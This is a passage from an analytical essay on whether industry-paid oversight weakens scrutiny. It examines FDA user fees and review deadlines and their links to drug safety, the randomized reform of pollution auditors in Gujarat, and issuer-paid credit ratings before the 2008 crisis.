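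After the withdrawal, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, to review the whole drug-safety system. *Resources for the Drug Safety System*, the funding chapter of the resulting National Academies report, compared staff numbers in 1996 and 2004. New-drug review staff paid from fees rose from 600 to 1,320, while the Office of Drug Safety, which monitored drugs on sale, grew from 52 to 90. Staff elsewhere in the drug centre also did this monitoring, so the figure of 90 understates the total effort. The centre estimated that in 2004 its staff spent 393 staff-years on the safety of marketed drugs and 700 on safety before approval.

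Some staff told the committee they had noticed no effect from the fees. Others felt rushed, and knew that people would lose their jobs if companies became unhappy enough to end the fees. Managers said that any responsible agency would have such targets. The committee did not object to targets in principle and was most troubled by the "strings", or restrictions on how the fees could be spent. It preferred that taxes fund the new safety work, but said that Congress should greatly loosen the restrictions if it relied on fees instead.

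Congress mostly chose to rely on fees. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 renewed them and removed the three-year limit on the monitoring they could fund. It also let the FDA order studies and label changes after approval and require safety plans for riskier drugs. Fees can now pay for collecting reports of side effects, improving databases and enforcing the new powers. They still cannot pay for routine factory inspections unconnected with an application, or for checking advertisements for drugs already on sale.

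The FDA's financial report divides spending by department and type of cost, so it is hard to say how much of the fee money now goes on monitoring. It does list Sentinel, a system that searches insurance claims and health records for signs of harm. Sentinel received $10 million from the fees in 2025, or 0.7% of the fee money that the FDA spent. Nearly half of the $10 million went on developing the system, and $2.4 million went on analysing safety issues.

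### Studies that companies owed the FDA

Companies often promise further studies as a condition of approval. Before 2007 the FDA could do little if they broke the promise. The 2002 renewal required the agency to list on its website the companies that failed to complete their studies, and allowed it to make them tell doctors about the failure. The 2007 law added fines for companies that did not carry out studies the agency had ordered.

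Many studies were still late. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin et al., 2017) followed more than 600 of them and found that after five to six years about a fifth had not started and only a little over half were complete. In 2015 GAO reported that the FDA's records of such studies were incomplete and out of date, which made the studies difficult to monitor systematically.

Some studies may be late because patients are hard to recruit, especially once they can get the drug without joining a trial. The spending restrictions cannot explain the weak enforcement, because the FDA has been allowed to pay for enforcement with fees since 2007. The performance goals are a more likely link with funding, because the agency answered to industry mainly for the speed of its reviews, and no company had much reason to demand that it chase overdue studies. But nobody has shown that this was the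 cause, and the poor record-keeping could be an ordinary management failure. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* does include a section on required postmarket studies.

### The case for the fees

The fees sped up drug reviews, as Congress intended. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) states that reviews averaged more than 29 months in 1992, when 70% of new medicines were first approved abroad. The median is now 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority drugs, and about 70% of new medicines are first approved in the United States. The Chamber is a business lobby, and it compares an average with a median, which exaggerates the gap if a few very slow reviews pulled up the average. But GAO's medians also fell by about half. Critics can accept that patients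 got useful drugs sooner and still ask whether the deadlines also let through more dangerous drugs.

The fees also paid for scientists whom Congress was not funding. According to the National Academies, public money for new drug review stayed roughly flat after inflation in the years following the Act. Defenders of the fees argued that without them the old delays would return, and that the agency's budget would rise and fall with the political climate. Congress might have paid more if the fees had not existed, but the backlog had built up when taxpayers were funding the reviews.

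The complaint that the fees left safety monitoring underfunded also needs some qualification. Figures from the Congressional Research Service suggest that the FDA had only about 50 people monitoring side effects in 2002. The Office of Drug Safety had grown to 90 by 2004, and most of that growth seems to have come once fees could help pay for it. Since 2007 the fees have supported monitoring that might otherwise have had to compete with food inspection for public money. Reviewers also look for harm before a drug goes on sale, so hiring more of them is spending on safety too.

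In a 2022 investigation for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, Maryanne Demasi reported that industry provided 96% of the budget of Australia's medicines regulator and 86% of the British regulator's, compared with 65% for the FDA's work on drugs. Australia's regulator charges companies an annual fee for each product on its register and uses part of the money for monitoring. So industry funding does not in itself keep a regulator from monitoring drugs already on sale. The FDA's early neglect of that work was due more to limits on how it could spend the money than to the money's source.

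### The renewal due in 2027

The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires on 30 September 2027, and the agency has already negotiated the next agreement, for 2028 to 2032. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 sessions with industry between November 2025 and early January 2026, of which 14 were about review before approval and 6 about safety afterwards. It lists three with patients, consumer groups and others in the same period. Consumer groups therefore had less time to make their case, though the number of meetings does not show who got their way. At the sixth meeting with these groups, in April 2026, the FDA (2026) presented an agreement it had already drafted. The groups raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data.

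The proposed terms would cut the base for fee revenue by $48.3 million, about 3% of the 2025 target (Akin Gump, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, 2026). Hobbs's *Watchdog Wednesday* (2026) describes the deal as the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before it, with less hiring. The agency would reserve enough money to restore its review staff to the 2025 level and would keep spending fees on the drug-safety system. Companies would pay half the usual application fee if they had started at least one early trial in the United States after October 2027. This discount has more to do with industrial policy than with a drug's risks.

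BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association and one of the lead negotiators, supports the agreement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce does too, though it complains that the FDA sends back too many applications that it eventually approves. The *Weekly Checkup*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, warns that staff turnover may be the main obstacle, since the agreement's promises depend on experienced reviewers and inspectors. Money alone has not solved the staffing problem. In 2025 the FDA's drug centre filled only one of four new reviewer posts that a workload adjustment to the fees had paid for, and the agency's unspent fee money rose from $297 million to $414 million.

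The FDA must send Congress its proposal for renewing the fees by 15 January 2027. A senior FDA official does not expect the results of the November 2026 midterm elections to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. At the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA had enough fee money in reserve to run the programme for about 11.5 weeks. The proposed agreement would lower the maximum reserve from 14 weeks, leaving the agency more exposed if Congress renewed the fees late.

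## Did the review deadlines that came with the fees let riskier drugs through?

The deadlines probably let a few riskier drugs through, though the evidence is thin and FDA economists reject the best-known part of it. In several studies, drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs. Even if the deadlines caused those problems, reviewers may have applied the same standard too hastily rather than lowered it. Faster reviews also got useful drugs to patients sooner, and that benefit could have outweighed even a real increase in harm.

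### How the deadlines work

The review period starts when a company submits its application. To be sure of keeping its fees, the FDA must decide on 90% of applications by the deadline, which since 2002 has been six months for priority drugs and ten months for standard ones.

Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007) point out in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* that these goals reward punctuality more than speed. Reviewers get no extra credit for finishing a standard drug in three months. Once month ten has passed, the drug counts as late whether the decision comes one week later or two years later. An office with 40 applications can be late on four of them and still reach 90%, so its managers have good reason to concentrate on the drugs that can still meet the deadline. Carpenter and his co-authors therefore expected approvals to pile up just before the deadline and drop off just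 after it.

### The dispute over near-deadline drugs

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published the best-known test with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They examined drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved from 1950 to 2005, and found that approvals bunched before deadlines once the deadlines existed. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a boxed warning, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label, compared with 3% of the other drugs.

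The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that, in his corrected figures, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had a serious problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. The correction lowered the odds of a serious problem for near-deadline drugs from about five times those for other drugs to a little over three times.

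Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so four or five missing warnings made a large difference.

Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. The share was 28% in Carpenter's corrected data, so he and Throckmorton must have counted differently. The agency described the deadlines as guidelines that its managers could miss, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

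Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with a larger set of data, covering the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under the six-month limit, they estimated that the chance of approval rose eightfold between the fourth month and the sixth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Standard drugs are a better test because their limit changed. Approvals peaked in the twelfth month while the limit was 12 months, and in the tenth after Congress cut it to ten. Before 1993 there was no peak in either month. It is hard to see what besides the deadline could have moved the peak.

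The safety analysis followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It counted a drug as near-deadline if the FDA approved it in the last two months before its limit. It adjusted for the disease each drug treated, the year of submission, whether the drug had priority review, how many drugs already treated the disease, and how many approvals the company had won before. The ranges in the table are based on its standard errors.

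| What happened after approval | Odds for near-deadline drugs, as a multiple of the odds for others | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New boxed warning | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Company stopped selling a dosage form | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Drugs approved near the deadline also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. The result for discontinued dosage forms is consistent with no effect, and it is the weakest sign of danger, since companies often drop a tablet strength because few people buy it. The withdrawal figure is alarmingly high, but withdrawals are so rare that the true multiple could be anywhere from modest to very large.

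FDA staff disputed this analysis too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that it contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected the data and accounted for those differences, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". They were defending their employer, whereas Carpenter takes no research money from the FDA or drug companies. But with so few cases, a small and reasonable change to the data could make the result disappear.

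Some support came from a study of 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third of them (71) had a safety problem after approval, and those approved near their deadlines had significantly more such problems, according to a summary in Patient Care, a publication for doctors. Most of the problems were less dramatic than those in the earlier dispute. The 123 problems included 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety notices and 3 withdrawals. Many of the drugs must also appear in Carpenter's data, so the study is not an entirely independent test.

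### Hurried reviews or harder drugs?

Even a solid link between approval near the deadline and later safety problems would not prove that haste caused them, because the drugs the FDA approves in the last two months are not a random sample. Suppose reviewers take equal care over every drug, but finish 50 simple ones by month seven and need until month ten for 50 difficult ones. If 5% of the simple drugs and 15% of the difficult ones later cause serious trouble, the drugs approved near the deadline will cause it three times as often, even though nobody hurried.

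The 2007 paper also reports that drugs approved just before the deadline had substantially different histories from drugs approved after it, which counts against this explanation. If difficulty were all that mattered, the drugs approved last should have the most problems, since they took longest. But a company whose drug missed the deadline may have used the delay to supply more data, so the comparison is imperfect.

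Rushed reviews could plausibly cause harm through the drug's label, which reviewers write last. The label gives the dose and lists which patients should avoid the drug. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs under the deadlines were less likely than earlier ones to go before an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts who question the evidence in public. Drugs approved near their deadlines seemed even less likely to go before a committee, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

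It is less obvious why a rushed reviewer would approve a doubtful drug, since a letter listing its problems also meets the deadline and hands the work back to the company. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) suggests that reviewers do so because the number of approvals is visible at once, while side effects may take years to appear, and because companies and patient groups press for approval.

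Cohen and colleagues' own study avoids some of the problems with formal deadlines by looking at the time of year when drugs were approved. Between 1980 and 2016, 15% of American approvals came in December, compared with about 8% if they had been spread evenly over the year. Regulators in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea also approved far more drugs in December than in other months. Approvals in China, Japan and South Korea rose before Lunar New Year, but American and European ones did not. Cohen and colleagues knew of no regulator with a formal year-end quota, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September, so they think officials were trying to finish pending work before the holidays.

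Drugs approved in these rushes had significantly more reported side effects, including deaths. The gap was wider for December approvals in years when the regulator had approved few drugs earlier on, as we would expect if haste were the cause. The December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications for December approval. Reported side effects are an imperfect measure of harm, because drugs with more users get more reports. Still, how hard a drug is to evaluate is less likely to be related to its approval month than to the length of its review, so this is probably the better evidence that hurried reviews let problems through. It also means that regulators hurry even without fees.

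### Does a faster review do more harm?

Other studies test whether drugs with shorter reviews cause more harm, regardless of the deadline. In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) examined 310 drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 2001. She counted the serious reactions that doctors and patients reported in each drug's first two years on sale, and adjusted for how many people took the drug, their age and sex, how novel it was and whether it had already been on sale abroad. The reports totaled 96,751, of which 17,797 involved a death.

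A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary of Olson's study from AHRQ, the federal health-research agency that helped pay for it. The average drug had 312 reports of serious reactions, so 12% is about 37 more. Once Olson accounted for review speed, it made little difference whether a drug had come in under the fee programme, so if the fees did harm, it was mostly by shortening reviews.

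Henry Grabowski, an economist at Duke University, and Richard Wang, a physician, instead found no significant link between review time and serious reactions. Their paper, *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, used the same FDA reports for 293 drugs approved from 1992 to 2002 and measured use by sales. In one version of their model, a review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug each year, but they suspected that a few unusual drugs were responsible. The two studies cover different years and measure drug use differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

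Grabowski and Wang also explain why the fees could have made drugs either safer or riskier. With a fixed number of reviewers, a shorter review means more risk. But the fees paid for more reviewers, who can do the same checks in less time, so a review of any given length carries less risk. Larger clinical trials, which became more common in the same years, also reduced risk. The net effect depends on which of these changes was bigger, which can't be determined from theory.

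They did find that drugs caused fewer problems when other countries had used them first. A drug sold abroad for a year before its American launch had about 20 fewer serious reports a year in the United States, where the average was 60. Europeans had, in effect, already tested it on a large population. Faster American reviews shorten that head start, but both studies control for it as a separate influence, so they may understate the harm from faster reviews.

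The FDA reviews drugs for deadly diseases fastest, and these drugs tend to be more dangerous. Grabowski and Wang estimated that a priority drug had 57 more serious reports a year than a similar standard one. A study that does not fully adjust for this will overstate the harm from fast review by including dangers that come from the disease or the drug.

### What patients gained

Faster approval also helps patients, who get the drug sooner, and companies, which can sell it for longer before the patent expires. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to weigh these gains against the harm in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*. An earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), estimates the gain at $11 billion to $13 billion for companies and $5 billion to $19 billion for patients. The combined gain is $18 billion to $31 billion, which the paper converts to 180,000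 to 310,000 years of life.

Philipson's team compared this with a loss of at most 56,000 years of life from drugs that companies had to withdraw. They called this figure an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the fee law and assumed that no patient benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

The life-years gained seem to include company profits as well as benefits to patients, because they match the total gain divided by $100,000. Converting only patients' gains at that rate gives between 50,000 and 190,000 life-years, and the lower figure is smaller than the possible loss.

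The estimate of the loss also relies on reports sent to the FDA, and these reports miss most side effects. They linked 1,349 deaths to the painkiller Vioxx. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues compared Californian patients on Vioxx with patients on similar drugs, and estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks, 44% of them fatal. The low end of that range implies about 39,000 deaths. Philipson's team assumed 16 years of life lost per death, which would make the loss more than 600,000 years, twice their highest estimate of the gain.

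Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, said that Graham's figures were "not real deaths" but the product of a mathematical model. It is also unclear how much of the harm the fees caused, because a few more months of review might not have revealed the heart risk. But the example shows how much such calculations depend on one widely used drug.

### A lower standard, a hurried one or a different balance

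People who say that the fees made drugs less safe may mean that the FDA lowered its written standard of evidence, that it applied the same standard too hastily, or that it knowingly accepted more risk in exchange for earlier access. Correcting a lowered standard would take a new rule, and correcting haste would take more time or staff, but accepting more risk might be the right decision.

There is little evidence that the fees lowered the written standard for approval. The performance goals set dates for decisions, not how much proof a drug needs. The FDA did relax its requirements in 1992, when it began approving some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, such as slower tumour growth, before anyone knew whether patients lived longer. But that policy grew out of pressure from AIDS activists in the 1980s, and only 27 of the 293 drugs in Grabowski and Wang's study used it. A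 simple comparison of drugs approved before and after 1992 would mix the policy's effects with those of the fees.

The near-deadline studies are the best evidence on haste because they compare drugs that the same agency judged under the same law. A general lowering of the standard would affect drugs approved in month five as much as those approved in month ten, so a gap between them must come from haste or from a difference in the drugs themselves. The method cannot detect haste that affected every drug equally, because near-deadline drugs would then look no worse than the others.

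If the FDA knew about a risk and deliberately accepted it, the warning should be on the label from the start. Grabowski and Wang found such warnings on 5% of standard drugs, 24% of priority drugs and 44% of those approved on early signs of benefit. Six of the eight drugs with the most serious reports per dose sold had a boxed warning at approval. In these cases the FDA evidently knew the drug was dangerous and judged it worth approving. In a study that RAPS reported, FDA officials said that for drugs that treat more serious conditions "a greater degree of inherent risk is medically acceptable".

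Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) also offer an argument against blaming haste, in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. Priority drugs and those with an initial boxed warning were more likely to have serious problems later, but other easily counted information from the review generally did not predict them. The FDA team concluded that reviewers might have been unable to foresee these problems with the data they had. That is plausible for rare side effects, which a trial of a few thousand people will usually miss. It is less convincing for a confusing label or a dose that was too high, since a careful reader may notice problems that are hard to count.

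Comparisons of drugs before and after 1992 cannot separate haste from a changed balance, and they disagree on whether safety got worse. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings. Wolfe (2014), a physician writing in the *BMJ*, described a newer study in which boxed warnings and withdrawals had increased.

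An increase could also mean that regulators had become better at finding problems. *How safe are new drugs?*, a study of Canadian approvals, found that the share of new drugs withdrawn did not change between 1990 and 2009. But reports of side effects rose by 799% from 1998 to 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. If monitoring had improved that much, a constant withdrawal rate might mean that the reviews before approval had become laxer. Checking this would require internal documents on why the regulator approved and withdrew each drug.

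The US FDA's power since 2007 to order label changes could also have led to more warnings without any change in the drugs. It seems to have had less effect than one might expect. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that a review of 560 drugs found no significant change in the overall time to a first safety action, though some kinds of action came earlier.

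None of these studies can isolate the effect of industry's money, because the fees, the deadlines and the extra reviewers arrived together. Olson's results suggest that speed mattered more than the fees, but the fees paid for the faster reviews. A clean test would need a taxpayer-funded agency with the same deadlines and staff. The 180-day limit of 1962 doesn't provide that test, because the FDA seldom met it. The December rushes in other countries suggest that a taxpayer-funded FDA would also have hurried some drugs, but they don't show how many.

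## What happens when a company chooses and pays its own assessor?

Assessors chosen and paid by the firms they assess report many failures as narrow passes. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Researchers randomly decided which firms would keep choosing and paying their auditors, which nobody could do with the FDA's fees. Evidence from credit ratings is similar, though economists disagree about how much of the agencies' generosity was due to bias.

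### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered each of the state's most polluting factories to hire and pay a private auditor for a yearly environmental audit. The auditor had to visit three times a year, sample the wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules for auditors looked strict. Each team needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could stay with the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

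In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000. The low prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

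### The experiment

Duflo and her co-authors tested a new system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered proper sampling and left a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others earned 40,000 or 35,000.

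Near the end, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants in the old system without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' figures with independent measurements in both groups. The difference was starkest for particles in chimney gas, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New system |
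|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Independent rechecks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the limit, while the rechecks put 59% above it.

The rechecks found no cluster of readings just under the limit like the one in the auditors' reports. They would have found one if factories had cleaned up only as far as the law required, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most of them could just meet. The rechecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for auditors to write down a narrow pass than to measure and document a very low reading. So some of the false reports probably came from auditors skipping work, and did not help the client.

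Across all the pollutants, auditors in the old system reported readings as legal 29 percentage points more often than the rechecks did. The new system cut that gap by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more violations in the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't have come just from better auditors joining the new system.

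Factories in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than the other group's. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the team belongs to, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

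The estimated fall depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up, which makes sense because they had the most to fear from honest reports. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half received a closure warning or lost their electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. The law set the threshold for severe penalties at the limit itself, but in practice the regulator rarely acted harshly until pollution was several times higher.

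### Which part of the new system worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, rechecks and bonuses, because every plant in the new system got all four. Auditors in that system also earned nearly twice the usual fee. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each part separately, so the experiment does not show that changing who pays would have been enough on its own.

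Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on one another. If a central fund pays but the factory still picks the auditor, auditors still profit from a reputation for leniency. If the regulator assigns the auditor but nobody rechecks the readings, the factory can bribe the auditor. Without rechecks, auditors could also accept a higher fee and keep making up readings.

Some evidence hints at the separate effects of bonuses and rechecks. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. This comparison is over time rather than between randomly assigned groups, so another change could explain the rise. In the old system, auditors reported more accurately after one of their clients had received a recheck. This suggests that checking helps even when the factory pays, but the paper describes the evidence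 as tentative.

I largely agree with the objection that the old system was so bad that almost any supervised alternative would have beaten it, and this limits how well the results apply elsewhere. The gap between reports and rechecks should be smaller in a market where auditors charge enough to do the work and fear exposure. The study also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the people who rechecked their work.

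The regulator fixed the list of pollutants that auditors had to measure, so the experiment also concerns only the severity threshold. It cannot show whether auditors who depend on clients would look for fewer kinds of harm if they chose the list themselves.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. They used to sell these grades to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974, so for about four years the two agencies graded the same bonds while issuers paid one and investors paid the other.

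Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The comparison with Moody's strengthens the study because a change in the economy or in the bonds should have affected both agencies' ratings.

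S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving $51,000 a year per bond in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees and for bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had the most to gain from a better rating. This is what one would expect if the agency feared losing its best clients.

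S&P chose when to switch, though, so this is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide. A higher rating may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same switches but finds that after the agencies began to charge issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default than ratings paid for by investors. When the issuer-paid agency gave a company a higher rating than the investor-paid agency did, the company tended to earn higher profits later. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency private information it would not otherwise see.

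If that is right, S&P's ratings rose because S&P had learned good news about its clients. The pattern Jiang and colleagues found does not rule this out, because private information probably matters most for weaker companies. An agency can know more about its clients and also rate them generously, so both could have contributed to the average rise of a fifth of a category.

### AAA ratings before the 2008 crisis

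The ratings that failed in the financial crisis were mostly on a newer product, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO). A CDO is a pool of debts, such as mortgage securities, which a bank divides into slices called tranches. Investors in the safest tranche are paid first, so that tranche can earn AAA, the top rating, even if many of the debts in the pool are risky. The larger the AAA tranche, the more the bank can sell at a high price.

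Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained data from one of the three big rating agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each deal that the agency's model allowed to be rated AAA with the share the agency approved. The approved share was 12.1 percentage points larger on average, and the gap was largest for the deals that looked worst under the model. In the fifth of deals with the smallest allowance, the model allowed 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. In the fifth with the largest allowance, the agency added almost nothing.

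The manager's experience, insurance and other protections for investors did not explain the adjustments, though such factors could justify departing from a model that leaves them out. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The agency also departed from its own standard for default risk. Until April 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA deals met the AAA standard, and most of the rest met only the AA standard, the next grade down. In the published version, Griffin and Tang (2012) conclude that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, three grades lower.

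All 916 deals came from an agency that issuers paid, so the study has no investor-paid group for comparison. Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* examines the motive more directly by comparing two teams inside the agency. It covers 355 deals that the ratings team had graded and that a surveillance team had reviewed within 180 days. The ratings team dealt with the banks and had to bring in business, while the surveillance team only monitored deals already sold.

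Both teams used the same model, but the surveillance team used more pessimistic assumptions. It assumed that defaults on the debts were about 15% more correlated, by the agency's measure, and it rated the debts' quality a third of a notch lower. The deals on which the two teams disagreed most about correlation later had worse downgrades. Under the surveillance team's assumptions, about a fifth of the deals had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's test for AAA, but the agency had not downgraded any of those tranches by the time of the review.

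Neither a fall in the market nor changes in the pool of debts seemed to explain the gap, which was already large before 2007. The surveillance team had the advantage of working later, but it usually had fewer staff and lower pay, so the most likely explanation is that it had no client to please.

### Shopping for a rating

Banks could easily shop for a rating agency. They had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew roughly what rating a deal would get before requesting it. If a bank and an agency could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency.

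*Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) reports that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if banks had shopped for favorable ratings. But more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, which gave banks less opportunity to shop. The paper also attributes the downgrades to statistical models that left out the chance of a downturn hitting all the debts at once.

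An agency can also inflate its own ratings to keep up with a rival, which economists call catering. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that agencies adjusted their CDO ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Making agencies publish every rating, as Bolton and colleagues suggest, would do little to address catering if all of them had already raised their ratings to match the most generous.

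### What can be said for client payment

The usual defence of client payment is that assessors have reputations to protect, and this held to some extent even in Gujarat. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo and the same co-authors measured the accuracy of 17 auditors hired by factories under the old system. Fifteen reported less pollution than the rechecks found, the worst by about 1.5 standard deviations, but a few were about right.

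Accurate auditors stayed in business and seem to have earned more. An auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy received about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few auditors this difference could be due to chance. The more accurate auditor's clients also faced 22% fewer costly penalties, a statistically significant difference. The researchers think clean factories hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they were clean. The head of the pollution board told them the board knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

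So reputation supported a few honest auditors in a mostly dishonest market, and the factories that most needed an honest audit were the least likely to buy one.

Having investors pay for ratings also causes problems. Investors have no reason to buy a rating they can get for free, so an agency they pay must keep its ratings private, and small investors may never see them. Investors also have their own interests, so having them pay may change the direction of the bias without removing it. A fund that already owns a bond loses money when an agency downgrades it, and a fund allowed to buy only highly rated bonds may welcome a generous rating on one that pays more interest.

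Many bad ratings may also have come from bad methods. Calomiris, in *The Debasement of Ratings*, distinguishes inflated ratings, which agencies raise on purpose, from low-quality ratings, which come from flawed measures of risk. Changing who pays might fix the first problem but not the second. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that rating shopping inflated ratings but argues that they would have been inaccurate without it, because S&P made similar errors where it had no fee to win.

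Payment alone also cannot explain why CDO ratings collapsed in 2007, because issuers had been paying for ratings for more than three decades by then. The products had become harder to check and the business more profitable. Moody's had also become a listed company, and former employees told investigators that it then put more emphasis on revenue and market share. Client payment probably did the most damage once these other pressures were in place, much as Bolton and colleagues' model of a boom would predict.

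### What reformers changed

The United States has mostly kept the system in which companies choose and pay their own auditors, but it has added supervision. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created a board, funded by a levy on listed companies, that decides who may audit those companies and can investigate and fine auditors. It also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

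Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, asked Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress declined. Gujarat's old system had such a rule, which limited an auditor to three years in a row at the same factory, but false reports were still common. A factory that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one.

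Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds may have improved after 2002. Griffin and Tang cite research by Cheng and Neamtiu that found these ratings became more accurate and timely. In the same years, the AAA tranches of CDOs grew beyond what the agency's model allowed, so whatever improved the bond ratings did not protect buyers of the newer product.

New York's 2008 agreement with the credit rating agencies had issuers pay in advance but still let them choose which agency to hire for the next deal. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to complex financial products, the closest American equivalent of the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat. The final Dodd-Frank Act only told the SEC to study the idea, and issuers kept choosing their agencies.

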